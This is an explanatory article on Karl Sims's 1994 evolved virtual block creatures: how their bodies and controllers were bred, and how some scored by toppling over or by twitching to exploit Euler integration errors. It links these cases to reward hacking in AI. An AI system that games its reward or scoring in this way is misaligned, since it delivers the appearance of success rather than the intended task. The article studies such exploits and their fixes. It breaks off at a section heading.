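# Karl Sims's 1994 evolved block creatures and the physics exploits they revealed

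## How the block creatures were grown, controlled and bred

Karl Sims's virtual creatures are simulated animals built from jointed rectangular blocks. In 1994, a computer program bred them to swim, walk, jump, follow a light and compete for a cube. Sims, a computer graphics researcher and artist, did the work at Thinking Machines Corporation, a Massachusetts supercomputer maker. All the creatures came from his program, which generated random bodies with random nervous systems, tested each one in a simulated physical world, kept those that scored best and made altered copies of them for the next round. He published two papers on the project that year, one at the SIGGRAPH computer graphics conference and one in the proceedings of Artificial Life IV, along with a four-minute video.

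The program also bred creatures that scored well in ways Sims had not intended. Some toppled over instead of walking, and others got their speed or height from mistakes in the simulated physics. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of such surprises that Sims co-authored, describes three of these cases. Understanding them requires some idea of how the program built a body and what it measured.

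### Sims and the work before his

Sims took a degree in life sciences at MIT and then a master's at its Media Lab. He was a research scientist and artist-in-residence at Thinking Machines from 1984 to 1987 and again from 1990 to 1996, according to the MacArthur Foundation's fellow biography, *Karl Sims* (1998). The company made the Connection Machine, which split a computation across many processors running at once. Sims likened it to a "refrigerator-sized GPU" in MIT CSAIL Alliances' *Karl Sims Podcast*. His job was to make pictures and animation that showed off the machine, and he also found and reported bugs in its software, as he recalled in Le Random's *Karl Sims & Alexander Mordvintsev on Merging Technology and Biology* (2025).

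Animators already knew how to calculate the motion of a jointed figure from the forces at its joints. The hard part was choosing the forces, and by the early 1990s several groups were using automatic search to do it. In *Sensor-Actuator Networks* (van de Panne and Fiume, 1993), the user still designed the body, specifying the shape, mass and joints of a flat figure and where to put its sensors. One figure, the "bounder", had five rigid links, four actuators and eight on-off sensors. The program tried random networks of connections between sensors and actuators, scored each by how far the figure travelled in a fixed time, and refined the best ones. Van de Panne and Fiume could also set the score to zero whenever the figure fell over, so falling was a known problem before Sims encountered it.

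In *Spacetime constraints revisited*, Ngo and Marks searched for controllers for two-dimensional jointed figures with a genetic algorithm, which breeds new candidate solutions from the better old ones. Like Sims, they ran their search on a Connection Machine, where finding a simple controller for a figure of five rods took 30 to 60 minutes on 4,096 processors.

In this earlier work, a person drew the body and the search supplied the controller. Sims let the search design the body too, in three dimensions, and decide how many elements the controller had, what each one computed and how they connected. He also added a growth process, so that the program could describe a leg once and build it several times. With these changes, the search could produce bodies that no animator would have drawn. It produced tall poles, for example, which a program that can only tune the controller of a five-link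 figure cannot do.

### Growing a body from a graph

Sims borrowed his vocabulary from biology. The genotype is the coded description of a creature, which the program copies and mutates. The phenotype is the creature that grows from it, including both body and controller. The controller is the network that turns sensor readings into forces at the joints. Morphology is the shape of the body, including its parts, their sizes and how they join. A fitness function is the formula that scores a creature's behaviour, and the score determines which creatures reproduce. A generation is one round of growing, testing, selecting and breeding the population.

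The genotype in Sims's system is a directed graph, a set of nodes joined by one-way connections, that gives instructions for assembling a creature. Each node describes one type of block, including its dimensions, the type of joint that attaches it to its parent, the joint's limits, and a recursive limit, which caps how many times the node may produce a block when the graph loops back on itself. Each connection sets where on the parent's surface the child block attaches, at what angle and scale, and whether it is mirrored.

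There are seven joint types. A rigid joint allows no movement. A revolute joint is a hinge, and a twist joint turns about its axis. The universal, bend-twist and twist-bend joints each combine two rotations, and a spherical joint works like a ball and socket. Each independent rotation is one degree of freedom. If a joint bends past its limits, simulated springs push it back.

As an invented example, suppose a genotype's graph has three nodes named body segment, leg segment and tail. The names are only for the reader, since nothing in the genotype marks a block as a leg. The program starts at the root node, the body segment, and makes one block. That node connects back to itself and has a recursive limit of four, so the program adds three more blocks in a chain. If the connection has a scale of 0.8, each block is four fifths as long as the one before, and the last is about half as long as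 the first.

Two more connections run from the body segment to the leg segment. They are identical except that one has reflection turned on, so every body segment gets matching left and right legs. The leg segment also connects to itself, with a recursive limit of two, so each leg has an upper and a lower block. The connection that attaches the tail has a "terminal-only" flag. The program ignores this connection until the chain of body segments reaches its recursive limit, so only the last body segment grows a tail.

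The finished creature has 21 blocks: four in the body, sixteen in the legs and one tail. Three nodes are enough to describe it, so a single mutation can change many blocks. A change to the length of the leg segment alters all sixteen leg blocks together. Raising the body's recursive limit from four to five adds a new segment with its pair of legs, five blocks in all. Symmetry and repetition arise easily in this scheme, whereas a genotype that listed every block separately would need many lucky mutations to produce the same result. A few mutations to one dimension of one node can also stretch a squat creature into a tall one.

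### The controller

The nervous system grows along with the body. Each node of the body graph contains a smaller graph of sensors, neurons and effectors, and the program copies this circuitry into every block it makes from that node. An effector is an output of the controller that applies force at one degree of freedom of a joint. In the example above, each of the sixteen leg blocks would have its own copy of the leg circuit.

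Neurons and effectors in a block may take input from the parent block or from child blocks, so a wave of activity can pass down a chain of segments. Sims also allowed a central group of neurons that belongs to no block. This group, which the program copies only once, can synchronise the whole body.

Sims gave the diagrams for one evolved swimmer, which paddles with four similar flippers. Its genotype contains two joint-angle sensors and eight neurons, and the controller grown from it has eight such sensors, two for each flipper, and seventeen neurons. Sims noted that it can be hard to work out how such a controller functions and that some of its components may do nothing. He considered it an advantage of artificial evolution that nobody has to understand the result. But because the controllers were hard to understand, nobody was likely to spot an exploit by reading the genotype, and someone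 had to watch the creature move or distrust its score.

Sims used three types of sensor:

- Joint-angle sensors report the current angle of each degree of freedom.
- Contact sensors, one for each face of each block, give 1.0 when something touches the face and −1.0 otherwise. They do not distinguish the ground from another part of the same creature.
- Photosensors give the direction of a light source relative to the block, as three coordinates.

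He switched them on as the task required. Creatures on land had contact sensors, and creatures bred to follow a light had photosensors.

Sims let each neuron compute one of 23 functions, whereas every unit in a textbook neural network adds up its inputs and applies the same simple function. Some of the 23 are plain arithmetic: a neuron can add, multiply or divide its inputs, pick the smallest or largest, or take an absolute value or a sign. Others are sine, cosine, arctangent, logarithm, powers and the S-shaped sigmoid curve common in neural networks. A few work more like program statements, such as an "if", a test of whether one input exceeds another, a test of a sum against a threshold, and a blend between two values. The rest deal with time. They integrate, differentiate or smooth a signal, hold a value in memory, or oscillate as a smooth wave or a sawtooth. A neuron takes at most three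 inputs, each from a sensor, another neuron or a constant, and multiplies each by a weight before using it. Sims compared the result to a dataflow program, and thought it less faithful to biology but more likely to produce interesting behaviour. The two oscillators are important for locomotion because they produce a rhythm even when their inputs never change, so one oscillator wired to one effector is enough to make a limb wag.

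Signals move through the network in discrete steps, taking one step to pass through each neuron. Sims ran two of these steps for every step of the physics simulation, to shorten the delay between a sensor and the joint that responds to it.

The control system ends in effectors, each of which takes one value from a neuron or a sensor, multiplies it by a constant weight and applies the result as a force at its joint. The force may be positive or negative, so one effector can both push and pull. Sims made the maximum force proportional to the largest cross-sectional area of the two blocks that the joint connects. Muscles in real animals have a similar limit. If every length in a creature grows by a factor *s*, its maximum force grows as *s*² and its mass as *s*³, so the force available per unit of mass falls as 1/*s*. A creature twice as large in every dimension can therefore produce only half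 the acceleration.

The ceiling kept creatures from growing ever stronger muscles, but it did not stop them from wasting energy. Sims suggested that future scoring could divide distance by energy spent, but the 1994 experiments did not penalize creatures for the energy their effectors used, however frantically they moved.

### One generation

Most runs began with a population of random genotypes, typically 300. In a few cases, Sims started a run from creatures that had evolved in an earlier one. For example, he put an evolved water snake on land, where it evolved further into a crawler.

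The program screened out unviable creatures before testing the rest. A creature with more than a set number of blocks got a fitness of zero. If a creature's blocks overlapped when it was first grown, the program ran a short simulation to see whether the collision rules would push them apart. If the blocks still overlapped afterward, the creature also got zero. If too few of the initial creatures earned a positive score, the program generated more random genotypes to replace the ones that failed.

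The program then tested each creature for perhaps ten seconds of simulated time. Swimming and walking were scored essentially on speed, jumping on height, and following on average speed towards a light in several positions. In the cube contest, the score depended on how close each of the two rivals ended up to the cube. In the single-creature tasks, the program estimated the score during the test and stopped early if a creature did not move at all or was doing somewhat worse than the weakest survivor of the previous generation.

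The 60 highest-scoring creatures out of 300 survived, and their offspring filled the other 240 places. Each survivor had offspring in proportion to its score. This rule lets exploits spread, because selection uses only a creature's score and not how the creature earned it. If a physics error gives a creature ten times the usual score, that creature leaves ten times the usual number of offspring, and they inherit the exploit.

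For every new creature the program picked one of three methods of reproduction at random.

| Method | Share of offspring | Expected number out of 240 | What the program does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asexual | 40% | 96 | Copies one parent and mutates the copy |
| Crossover | 30% | 72 | Copies nodes from one parent, then switches to the other at one or more points |
| Grafting | 30% | 72 | Redirects one connection of the first parent to a node of the second |

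In a crossover, the program lines up the nodes of both parents in two rows and copies nodes from one row until it reaches a switching point, where it moves to the other row. It copies each node's connections too, and if a connection now points past the end of the row, the program gives it a new target at random. Grafting keeps larger pieces intact. The program copies the first parent, picks one of its connections at random and points it at a random node of the second parent, then copies that node and everything below it into the child. A flipper that evolved in one family can therefore appear on the body of another, along with the circuit that drives it.

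Mutation mostly made small changes. The program altered numbers by random amounts in proportion to their current size, so it could fine-tune small values and still change large ones quickly. Occasionally it reversed a sign, swapped a joint type, moved a connection to another node, or added or deleted a connection. It also added a new random node to every graph, then removed the node if no connection attached to it. Because a large graph has more places to mutate than a small one, Sims lowered the mutation rates for larger graphs, keeping the average at one or more mutations per graph. Offspring of two parents sometimes mutated as well, at lower rates.

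A run lasted 50 to 100 generations. Populations tended to become uniform as one family took over, but separate runs could produce completely different ways of moving. Sims therefore made many runs and inspected the best creatures from each. The video also draws on many independent simulations, according to its web page, *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims 1994).

Sims ran the evolution on a Connection Machine CM-5. One processor stored the population and selected and bred the creatures, while the others each tested one creature at a time and sent back a score. With 32 processors, a population of 300 and 100 generations, a run took about three hours (about four for the cube contest). A rough calculation gives a similar figure. A hundred generations of 300 creatures make 30,000 tests, and if each test lasts ten seconds and runs at about real-time speed, 31 processors need some 2.7 hours.

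Some creatures took much longer to simulate than others. To keep the processors busy, the program for the single-creature tasks started the next generation before the slowest tests had finished, and left the creatures still being tested out of that round.

### The simulated physics

Sims's simulator used Roy Featherstone's method to calculate the acceleration of each block in a jointed body from its velocity and the forces on it. The amount of computation this method needs grows only in proportion to the number of blocks. Numerical integration then turned the accelerations into motion in small time steps. Collision detection identified blocks that had run into each other or the ground, and collision response determined the resulting forces. On land, the simulator also applied friction. For swimming, Sims switched gravity off and added a drag force on every exposed moving surface, but he did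 not simulate the motion of the water itself.

In *Aesthetically Evolved Virtual Pets*, the zoologist Thomas Ray reports a comment by Sims that the physics simulation was the hardest part of the code to write and took more than 95% of the computing time. By that figure, speeding up the breeding and nervous systems would have saved little time. Much faster runs required less physics computation, through longer time steps or cruder rules for contact, each of which introduces some error.

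The physics simulation had to be accurate. Sims warned in both papers that evolving creatures would inevitably exploit any bug that leaked energy into the simulation, and even rounding errors. In ordinary animation, an error that appears only in a contorted pose may never matter, because nobody puts a figure in that pose. An evolutionary run is likely to find such an error because it performs 30,000 tests and breeds from the creatures that score best. Taylor and Massey, who later rebuilt the system on ordinary PCs, credit the beauty of the creatures' movements as much to Sims's accurate simulation as to the evolved controllers. In *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers*, they also suspect that few people had tried to repeat the work because it required so much computing power and because physics code that is both accurate and fast is difficult to write.

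### Scoring loopholes and simulator exploits

The unintended behaviours came from scoring loopholes and simulator exploits. A scoring loophole lets a creature score highly without doing what the designer wanted, while still obeying the simulated physics. A simulator exploit lets it score highly by relying on an error in the simulated physics.

A simulator exploit would stop working in a flawless simulator, which distinguishes it from a loophole in the scoring. A tall creature that topples over would still cover ground, as a falling ladder does on a real floor, so its high walking score comes from a loophole. A swimmer that gets its speed from integration errors would lose its advantage, and so would a jumper that a faulty collision rule throws into the air, so both are simulator exploits. Lehman and colleagues make the same distinction, listing the toppling creatures under "misspecified fitness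 functions" and the swimmers and jumpers under "unintended debugging", since the swimmers and jumpers have in effect found bugs for the programmer.

The right fix for an exploit usually depends on its cause. More accurate arithmetic will not stop a creature from falling over, and a better formula for swimming speed leaves the faulty integrator in place for later creatures to exploit. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) makes a similar distinction for reward hacking, the general term for when an AI system gains reward in an effective but unintended way. A flawed reward calls for changing what earns reward, while a flawed environment calls for fixing bugs or tightening constraints. The paper adds that the boundary is fuzzy because the reward and the environment define the task together.

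Toppling was a scoring loophole because the creatures exploited no error in the physics, but Sims's remedy alone would make it look like a fault in the environment. He kept scoring walkers by their speed and did not correct any law of motion. Instead, he added a settling phase, a period of simulated time before scoring starts in which a creature sinks under gravity with its effectors off.

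## Walking: tall creatures that fell over

Sims tested his walkers on flat, motionless ground with gravity and friction. The program scored each creature on the horizontal speed of its centre of mass, the average position of all its material, over a trial of about ten seconds. The formula had no term for legs, steps or repeated movement, so any way of travelling horizontally counted.

Sims had hoped for clever limbs or snake-like motions. According to a 2018 account by Lehman and colleagues, the creatures instead evolved to be tall and rigid, and they fell over when the trial began. Some turned the fall into a somersault, which kept them moving forward for longer. In 1994 Sims had written only that it can be necessary to prevent land creatures from reaching high speeds "by simply falling over". The 2018 account gives no heights or scores, but a simplified calculation shows how much a fall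 could add to a creature's score.

### What a fall is worth

Imagine a thin, uniform rod of height *h* standing on one end, with a foot that stays in place as the rod topples. The centre of mass starts directly above the foot, at a height of *h*/2. When the rod lies flat, its centre of mass is *h*/2 to one side of the foot. Averaged over a ten-second trial, the rod's speed is:

score = (*h*/2) ÷ 10 = *h*/20 per second

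By falling over, a rod 4 metres tall moves its centre of mass 2 metres and scores 0.2 metres per second. It needs no controller, only a slight lean to start the fall.

Under Earth's gravity, a 4-metre rod that starts 5 degrees from the vertical hits the ground after about 1.9 seconds, then lies still for the other eight seconds of the trial. Its centre of mass reaches a peak sideways speed of √(*gh*)/3, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *h* is the rod's height. For this rod, that is about 2.1 metres per second, ten times its average over the trial. For swimmers, Sims gave extra weight to speed late in the trial so that a single initial push would count for less. He did not mention this weighting for walkers, and Lehman and colleagues describe the land score as a plain average.

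The sideways movement depends on friction. Gravity pulls straight down, so the sideways force has to come from the ground, which holds the foot in place while the rod turns about it. On a frictionless floor, the foot would slide backwards, the centre of mass would drop straight down, and the rod would score zero.

The calculation also suggests why the creatures were rigid. A tall stack of blocks with loose joints would crumple and drop much of its mass near the foot, while a stiff stack falls like the rod, so its upper blocks land as far from the foot as they had stood above it.

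A somersault could increase the score further. If the rod landed flat and then flipped over its far end, its centre of mass would finish 3*h*/2 from where it started, tripling the 4-metre rod's score to 0.6 metres per second. A passive rod could not do this, because the flip would need all the energy the fall released, and the impact would dissipate some of it. A creature with working joints could push off the ground to make up the difference, or fold its body so that it did not have to lift itself as far.

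### Why height evolved before a gait

Under this formula, every increase in height immediately raises the score. A rod 10% taller scores 10% more and leaves about 10% more offspring. Because mutations were also proportional, a family of poles could keep growing by similar percentages. The limit on muscle strength that held back large creatures did not affect falling, since gravity accelerates large and small bodies equally.

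A gait, by contrast, adds little to a creature's score until several things work together. The controller has to produce a repeating signal, the signal has to reach a joint, and the joint has to move a part that pushes against the ground more in one direction than the other. In *A virtual creatures model for studies in artificial evolution*, Miconi and Channon plotted the best score in each of 15 runs of their own version of Sims's system. In most runs, scores were low at first, while the creatures turned their joints as far as they would go and then stopped. Scores rose quickly once a creature evolved the first oscillating mechanism. In one run no interesting behaviour ever appeared, and in another progress began very late.

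Oscillation was harder to evolve in Miconi and Channon's system than in Sims's. They used only standard neurons, several of which had to combine to produce it, whereas Sims's creatures could acquire a ready-made oscillator in a single mutation. His runs therefore probably had a shorter period of low scores. Even so, a wagging limb does not necessarily move the creature, while a randomly generated tall body scores in the first generation by falling over.

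Once tall creatures had spread, they also made it harder for new gaits to survive. If 4-metre poles filled all 60 surviving places, a clumsy shuffler averaging 0.05 metres per second would die out before its descendants could improve. To survive, a new walker would have to exceed 0.2 metres per second almost as soon as it appeared. The poles were also a poor starting point for evolving walkers, because their rigid bodies had few moving joints for a controller to use.

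### The settling phase

Sims added a settling phase, in which the program ran the simulation without friction or effector forces until the height of the creature's centre of mass reached a stable minimum. The program then restored both and began measuring speed. Sims did not explain each condition separately, but their effects can be inferred from the mechanics.

When the effectors are off, a creature's jointed body sags under its own weight, and an oscillating controller cannot keep the body moving to prevent it from settling.

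Turning off friction also brings down creatures that need it to stand. A creature shaped like a stepladder can stand on rough ground because friction stops its feet from sliding apart. If it were still standing when scoring began, it could pull in a leg and score by falling. On a frictionless floor, its feet slide outward and it sinks during the settling phase. The lack of friction also prevents it from building up sideways speed, for the same reason that the rod would score zero there.

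The phase lasts until the creature reaches a stable minimum, so its length depends on the creature. A tall pole that starts almost upright falls slowly at first. If the 4-metre rod starts at a lean of only 1 degree, it takes about 2.7 seconds to reach the ground, so a fixed two-second delay would end while it was still falling.

After the settling phase, the rod lies flat and has no height left to convert into movement, so it can score only by moving its joints.

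Van de Panne and Fiume gave fallen figures a score of zero, which works when a person has designed the figure and knows which way up it belongs. Sims's evolved bodies had no correct posture, so a creature that lay flat and wriggled was a good result. He removed the energy of the initial pose so that he could leave posture to evolution.

### A possible gap in the rule

The wording of the rule suggests that some tall creatures could still pass, though neither Sims nor Lehman and colleagues report such a case. A tall block standing squarely on a flat base is already at a stable minimum, even though it would be lower lying on its side, because its centre of mass has to rise slightly before it can tip over.

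A block 4 metres tall and half a metre wide balances on its edge when tilted 7 degrees, which raises its centre of mass by only 1.6 centimetres. The fall that follows lowers the centre of mass by almost 1.8 metres, so a push that supplies less than 1% of the energy released is enough to start the fall. A small second block swinging on top might provide that push once the effectors came on. The centre of mass would move 2.25 metres sideways, for a score of 0.225 metres per second, slightly better than the thin rod's.

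The settling phase should catch towers that lean or have loose joints. A balanced column with rigid joints is harder to catch, and the creatures that fell over were tall and rigid. In the cube contest, where creatures could win by falling onto the cube, Sims let their bodies settle under gravity and also made taller ones start further back.

### Falling in later simulators

The same behaviour has appeared in software unrelated to Sims's. In *Centralized and Decentralized Control in Modular Robots and Their Effect on Morphology*, Kvalsund, Glette and Veenstra (2022) used the Unity game engine to breed simulated robots made of hinged modules, each about 8 centimetres tall. Much as Sims did, they measured how far a robot ended up from its starting point and ignored its height. They report that this task often leads to robots that somersault or fall over. This is good evidence that toppling exploits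 the scoring method and not an error in Sims's physics code. Such an error would be unlikely to reappear in an engine that other people wrote, but both systems simulate gravity and score distance.

Kvalsund and colleagues gave each robot two seconds to fall, with its controller off, before measuring. This delay suits small robots, because a rigid column of six modules, the average number in their initial populations, would fall in under a second from a lean of 1 degree. Miconi and Channon left the first eighth of each trial unscored, so that a creature could not do well by falling down and using its "sheer length". Their trials also lasted 100 simulated seconds, which made falling less worthwhile. A 4-metre rod gains 2 metres by falling, the same distance that a creature walking at 0.2 metres per second would cover in Sims's ten seconds. In Miconi and Channon's scored period, the walking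 creature would cover 17.5 metres.

A settling phase can also be used to stop robots from gaining distance by bouncing, which could make their scores erratic. *Morphological Development at the Evolutionary Timescale* (2020) gives this reason for dropping each robot from just above the ground and keeping its motors off for 9.42 seconds.

Some present-day work ends a trial early if the robot falls. *Reset Dependence Is Embodied* (2026) examines simulated robots from a collection whose bodies evolved for tasks such as moving forward quickly on flat ground. In some of its training set-ups, a trial ends if the robot's torso drops below a set fraction of its starting height. This rule would stop a toppling pole partway through its fall, but it would also stop a creature that started upright and then lay down to crawl, which Sims's rule allowed.

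### The gaits that evolved afterwards

When Sims discouraged falling, his land runs produced a surprising number of simple creatures that shuffled or hobbled along at fairly high speeds. Some walked with a lizard-like gait on the corners of their blocks. Others wagged a limb in the air, which rocked the body back and forth and moved it forward without any leg pushing against the ground.

More complex creatures pushed or pulled themselves along like inchworms, or crawled on one or more leg-like limbs. A few hopped by raising and lowering arm-like parts.

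The narrator of Sims's video, in a transcript on the Santa Fe Institute's online teaching site, Complexity Explorer, also describes individual creatures. Some of the simplest solutions had just two parts, and one fairly efficient creature moved as if it were rowing. One inchworm-like creature tended to go in circles. The former water snake became a successful side-winder. The fastest creature had what the narrator calls a "galloping-like stride".

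Two creatures in the video show how the role of falling had changed. A mutated relative of the rower tumbled along the ground. Creatures could still tumble after the settling phase, but because they started at rest in a settled pose, they had to power the movement with their own effectors. A hopping creature had protrusions on its arms that seemed to help keep it from tipping over, which suggests that losing its balance now slowed it down.

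### Did they walk?

Sims used "walking" loosely, for any movement on land. His web page for the video describes a test of the ability to "locomote" on land and creatures selected for "walking". According to a later biographical summary, however, his creatures jumped and tumbled but never achieved walking.

That claim is plainly wrong by Sims's definition, which counts even a shuffling block as a walker. It also conflicts with his report that some creatures used leg-like limbs to "successfully crawl or walk", and with the video narrator's remark that a crab-like competitor in the cube contest "walks well". The claim is easier to defend if walking means holding the body upright and stepping from one leg to another, because Sims reported no creature that clearly did this. The published evidence cannot settle every borderline case, because Sims gave no measured speeds or records of which parts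 touched the ground when. Miconi and Channon note that his account is purely qualitative and relies on screenshots.

Rewarding speed alone gives evolution no particular reason to produce upright steps, so people who wanted them had to add other criteria. In *Evolving Sims's creatures for bipedal gait*, Azarbadegan, Broz and Nehaniv biased the bodies of Sims-style creatures towards limbs with specialised roles. Their fitness function rewarded creatures for moving while carrying something and penalised them for falling. They report that two-legged bodies and a stepping gait evolved with these additions.

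## Swimming: energy from integration errors

Sims turned off gravity in his simulated water, so creatures could not gain speed by toppling. He also left out the ground. A swimmer started its trial at rest, could touch only its own body, and had only a drag force to push against.

### The simulated water

The program calculated drag separately for each exposed face of each block. It took the component of the face's velocity at right angles to the surface, the normal velocity, and applied a force in the opposite direction:

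drag = *k* × *A* × *v*

Here *A* is the area of the face, *v* is its normal velocity and *k* is a constant that sets how thick the fluid is. A face that slides along its own plane has no normal velocity, so it experiences no drag.

A flipper 1 metre long, half a metre wide and 10 centimetres thick pushes against the fluid with a face of 0.5 square metres when it moves broadside, but only 0.1 square metres when it moves edge-on. At the same speed, it meets a fifth of the drag edge-on, so a creature that sweeps the flipper back broadside and returns it edge-on gets a net push forward. Varying the speed of the stroke works less well than turning the flipper. If the flipper returns at the same angle but twice as fast, it meets twice the drag for half the time, and the two strokes cancel on a body heavy enough to stay almost still.

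The simulated fluid never moved. In real water a stroke sets up a flow that affects the next flipper, but in Sims's simulation every face met still fluid, whatever the face in front of it had just done. He thought this simple approximation was good enough for realistic-looking swimming and paddling.

This kind of drag always opposes the motion of the face, so it can only remove energy. The springs at the joint limits can return only the energy that a bending joint has put into them. In an accurate simulation, a swimmer therefore gets all its energy from its effectors. Sims had limited how hard the effectors could push, but that limit did not apply to energy added by numerical errors.

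### Scoring a swimmer

Sims scored swimmers on the speed of the centre of mass, with two refinements.

To deal with circling, Sims calculated speed from a creature's maximum distance from its starting point, not the length of its path. A creature that swims at 1 metre per second around a circle 2 metres across covers 10 metres in a ten-second trial but never gets more than 2 metres from the start. It scores 0.2 metres per second, while a creature swimming straight at the same speed scores 1.

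The second remedy was to give extra weight to speed late in the trial, which counted against a single initial push. Sims did not publish the weights, but an invented case shows why they might be needed. Suppose one creature launches itself at 2 metres per second and then drifts, with drag cutting its speed by 63% every two seconds. It travels almost 4 metres in ten seconds, an average of about 0.4 metres per second, and beats a creature that paddles steadily at 0.3. If speed in the last quarter of the trial counts three times as much as earlier speed, the drifter's weighted average falls to 0.27 and the paddler wins. Taylor and Massey used a similar weighting in their later version, but one-push swimmers still took over many runs.

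### Twitching for speed

Some of the early swimmers kept moving, but at unrealistic speeds. According to Lehman and colleagues, Sims's first simulator used Euler's method for numerical integration, which worked well for typical motion, but errors could build up when parts moved quickly. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts rapidly, which gave them "free energy" that drove them through the water. The account includes no speeds, twitching rates or step sizes, so the size of the effect has to be estimated from the mathematics of the method.

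Euler's method is the simplest way to turn accelerations into motion. At each step, the program treats the current velocity and acceleration as constant for a short time Δ*t* and calculates where everything will be at the end of it. *An Introduction to Physically Based Modeling* (Witkin and Baraff, 1997), a set of course notes for graphics programmers, describes what happens to a point that should travel around a circle forever. Each step moves the point along a straight line tangent to the circle, so it lands on a slightly larger circle and its path spirals outward. With shorter steps, the point still spirals outward, but more slowly.

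A swinging part goes wrong in the same way. The standard test case is an undamped oscillator, such as a weight on a frictionless spring. Its acceleration is −*ω*²*x*, where *x* is its displacement and *ω* sets how fast it swings: at *ω* = 2π radians per second, it completes one swing back and forth every second. For a weight of one unit, the energy is

*E* = ½*v*² + ½*ω*²*x*²

and a real oscillator keeps this value forever. One Euler step gives a new velocity and position:

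*v*′ = *v* − *ω*²*x*Δ*t*

*x*′ = *x* + *v*Δ*t*

When these go into the energy formula, squaring *v*′ produces the term −2*ω*²*xv*Δ*t*, and squaring *x*′ produces the same term with a plus sign. They cancel, leaving

*E*′ = *E* × (1 + (*ω*Δ*t*)²)

The term added to the energy at each step is a square, so it is positive wherever the oscillator is in its swing, and the gains compound. Teyssier (2025), in *Numerical Cosmology*, gives this result as a warning to people who simulate galaxies, because the same error would keep orbiting particles from staying bound.

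Suppose, for illustration, that each step lasts 1/30 of a second, the length of one frame in Sims's animations. A ten-second trial then has 300 steps. At *ω* = 1, where one swing takes more than six seconds, the energy grows about 1.4-fold over the trial. At *ω* = 2π, the energy grows about 390,000-fold, and the peak speed, which is proportional to the square root of the energy, grows about 630-fold.

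Euler's method would hardly have "worked well for typical motion" with errors this large, so Sims probably used shorter steps, or drag hid much of the error. With steps ten times shorter, the energy of a motion at one swing per second grows only 3.7-fold over ten seconds, but at three swings per second it still grows about 136,000-fold. A simulator could therefore seem accurate while creatures paddled at an ordinary pace, then fail badly when one began to twitch.

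### Why small parts, and why drag did not stop them

Lehman and colleagues do not say what was oscillating, but Sims's design had at least two candidates. One was the spring at each joint limit. An effector could also act like a spring if it took its input from its own joint's angle sensor with a negative weight, because it would then push back harder the further the joint bent.

Drag would have removed part of the extra energy. If *c* is the rate at which drag drains energy from the swing, the energy changes at each Euler step by a factor of about

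1 − *c*Δ*t* + (*ω*Δ*t*)²

Even with drag, the swing grows whenever *ω*²Δ*t* is greater than *c*, the rate at which drag drains energy. With the illustrative 1/30-second step, drag must drain energy at a rate of 1.3 per second to stop the growth at one swing per second, and 11.8 per second at three swings per second.

Small parts tip this balance strongly towards growth. Sims's strength rule gave a tiny block on a big body a muscle sized for the big body. Halving the tiny block in every dimension cuts its moment of inertia (its resistance to rotation) to 1/32. If the joint stays equally stiff, *ω*² rises 32-fold, while the rate at which drag damps the swing only doubles. Mutation could shrink a block gradually, and once a creature had begun to gain energy from the error, each reduction would have brought it more.

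Drag can itself add energy. Witkin and Baraff show that Euler's method can fail on a quantity that should decay to zero. A step longer than the decay time overshoots zero, and if the step is more than twice the decay time, each overshoot is larger than the last. A thin, light block with a broad face slows down quickly in Sims's water, so with a long enough step it would jerk back and forth ever faster. This would also look like twitching, but nobody has reported whether it happened in his runs.

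In accurate physics, a swimmer's centre of mass speeds up only if the fluid pushes it, because the forces between the creature's own blocks cancel. Extra energy alone therefore does not move it forward. Most likely, the twitching parts moved too fast and so pushed too hard against the water. Errors in the creature's total momentum may also have helped. Featherstone's method describes a body by the position of one block and the angles of its joints, and Euler steps in those angles do not exactly preserve momentum.

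In *The Power of Simulation*, the literary scholar Katherine Hayles mentions a momentum bug and describes creatures that grew paddle-like appendages and moved by hitting themselves with them. She does not say whether this happened in water, and the hitting suggests a fault in the collision rules, so her account is weak evidence about the twitching swimmers.

If the scoring already gave extra weight to speed late in a trial, it would have increased the exploit's advantage, because an error that compounds adds most of its speed near the end.

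### The integrator in the 1994 papers

By the time Sims published, his simulator used a Runge-Kutta-Fehlberg method. The two accounts together suggest that he switched to it from Euler's method to stop creatures from swimming by twitching. This is an inference, because Lehman and colleagues say only that Sims patched the exploits, and his 1994 papers don't mention an earlier integrator.

The standard fourth-order Runge-Kutta method calculates the rates of change four times per step, once at the start, twice at the midpoint and once at the end. It then averages the results, counting the midpoint values double. Halving the step size cuts the error in each step to about 1/32, compared with about a quarter for Euler's method.

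Fehlberg's version adds another calculation to get a second estimate of the same step. The difference between the two estimates approximates the error. If the difference is too large, the program shortens the step; if it is very small, the program can lengthen it. Sims's simulator typically took one to five steps per frame, each lasting between 1/30 and 1/150 of a second. One step could be enough for a creature drifting with its joints still, while rapid twitching would need more.

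For the undamped oscillator, the difference from Euler's method is enormous. Hoover and Hoover (2021), in *The Simplest Viscous Flow*, give an exact formula for the ordinary fourth-order method. At each step the energy changes by a factor of

1 − (*ω*Δ*t*)⁶/72 + (*ω*Δ*t*)⁸/576

For moderate steps this is a very small loss. Fehlberg's standard fourth-order coefficients instead give a very small gain, a factor of about 1 + (*ω*Δ*t*)⁶/187. The table shows the oscillator's energy after ten seconds if it starts with 1 unit and the step size stays fixed.

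| Method | Step | One swing per second | Three swings per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euler | 1/30 s | 390,000 | about 2 × 10⁴³ |
| Euler | 1/300 s | 3.7 | 136,000 |
| Ordinary fourth-order Runge-Kutta | 1/30 s | 0.9997 | 0.78 |
| Fehlberg's fourth-order formula | 1/30 s | 1.0001 | 1.09 |
| Fehlberg's fourth-order formula | 1/150 s | 1.0000 | 1.00003 |

The last two rows show the effect of adaptive time steps. At three swings per second, a creature would gain 9% in energy if the program always used its longest step. With five steps per frame, the gain nearly disappears.

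Fehlberg's method also takes less computation than Euler's for the same accuracy. The full method calculates the rates of change six times per step, or 1,800 times in a ten-second trial at one step per frame. Euler's method would need about 30 million steps to match its accuracy on the one-second swing. Physics already took up nearly all of Sims's computing time, so he could not have fixed the problem just by shortening the Euler steps.

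Adaptive time steps may also have discouraged twitching because a creature that forces the program to take short steps takes longer to simulate. The single-creature runs left the slowest tests out of each round, so a creature that twitched rapidly could miss its chance to reproduce.

### What adaptive steps cannot remove

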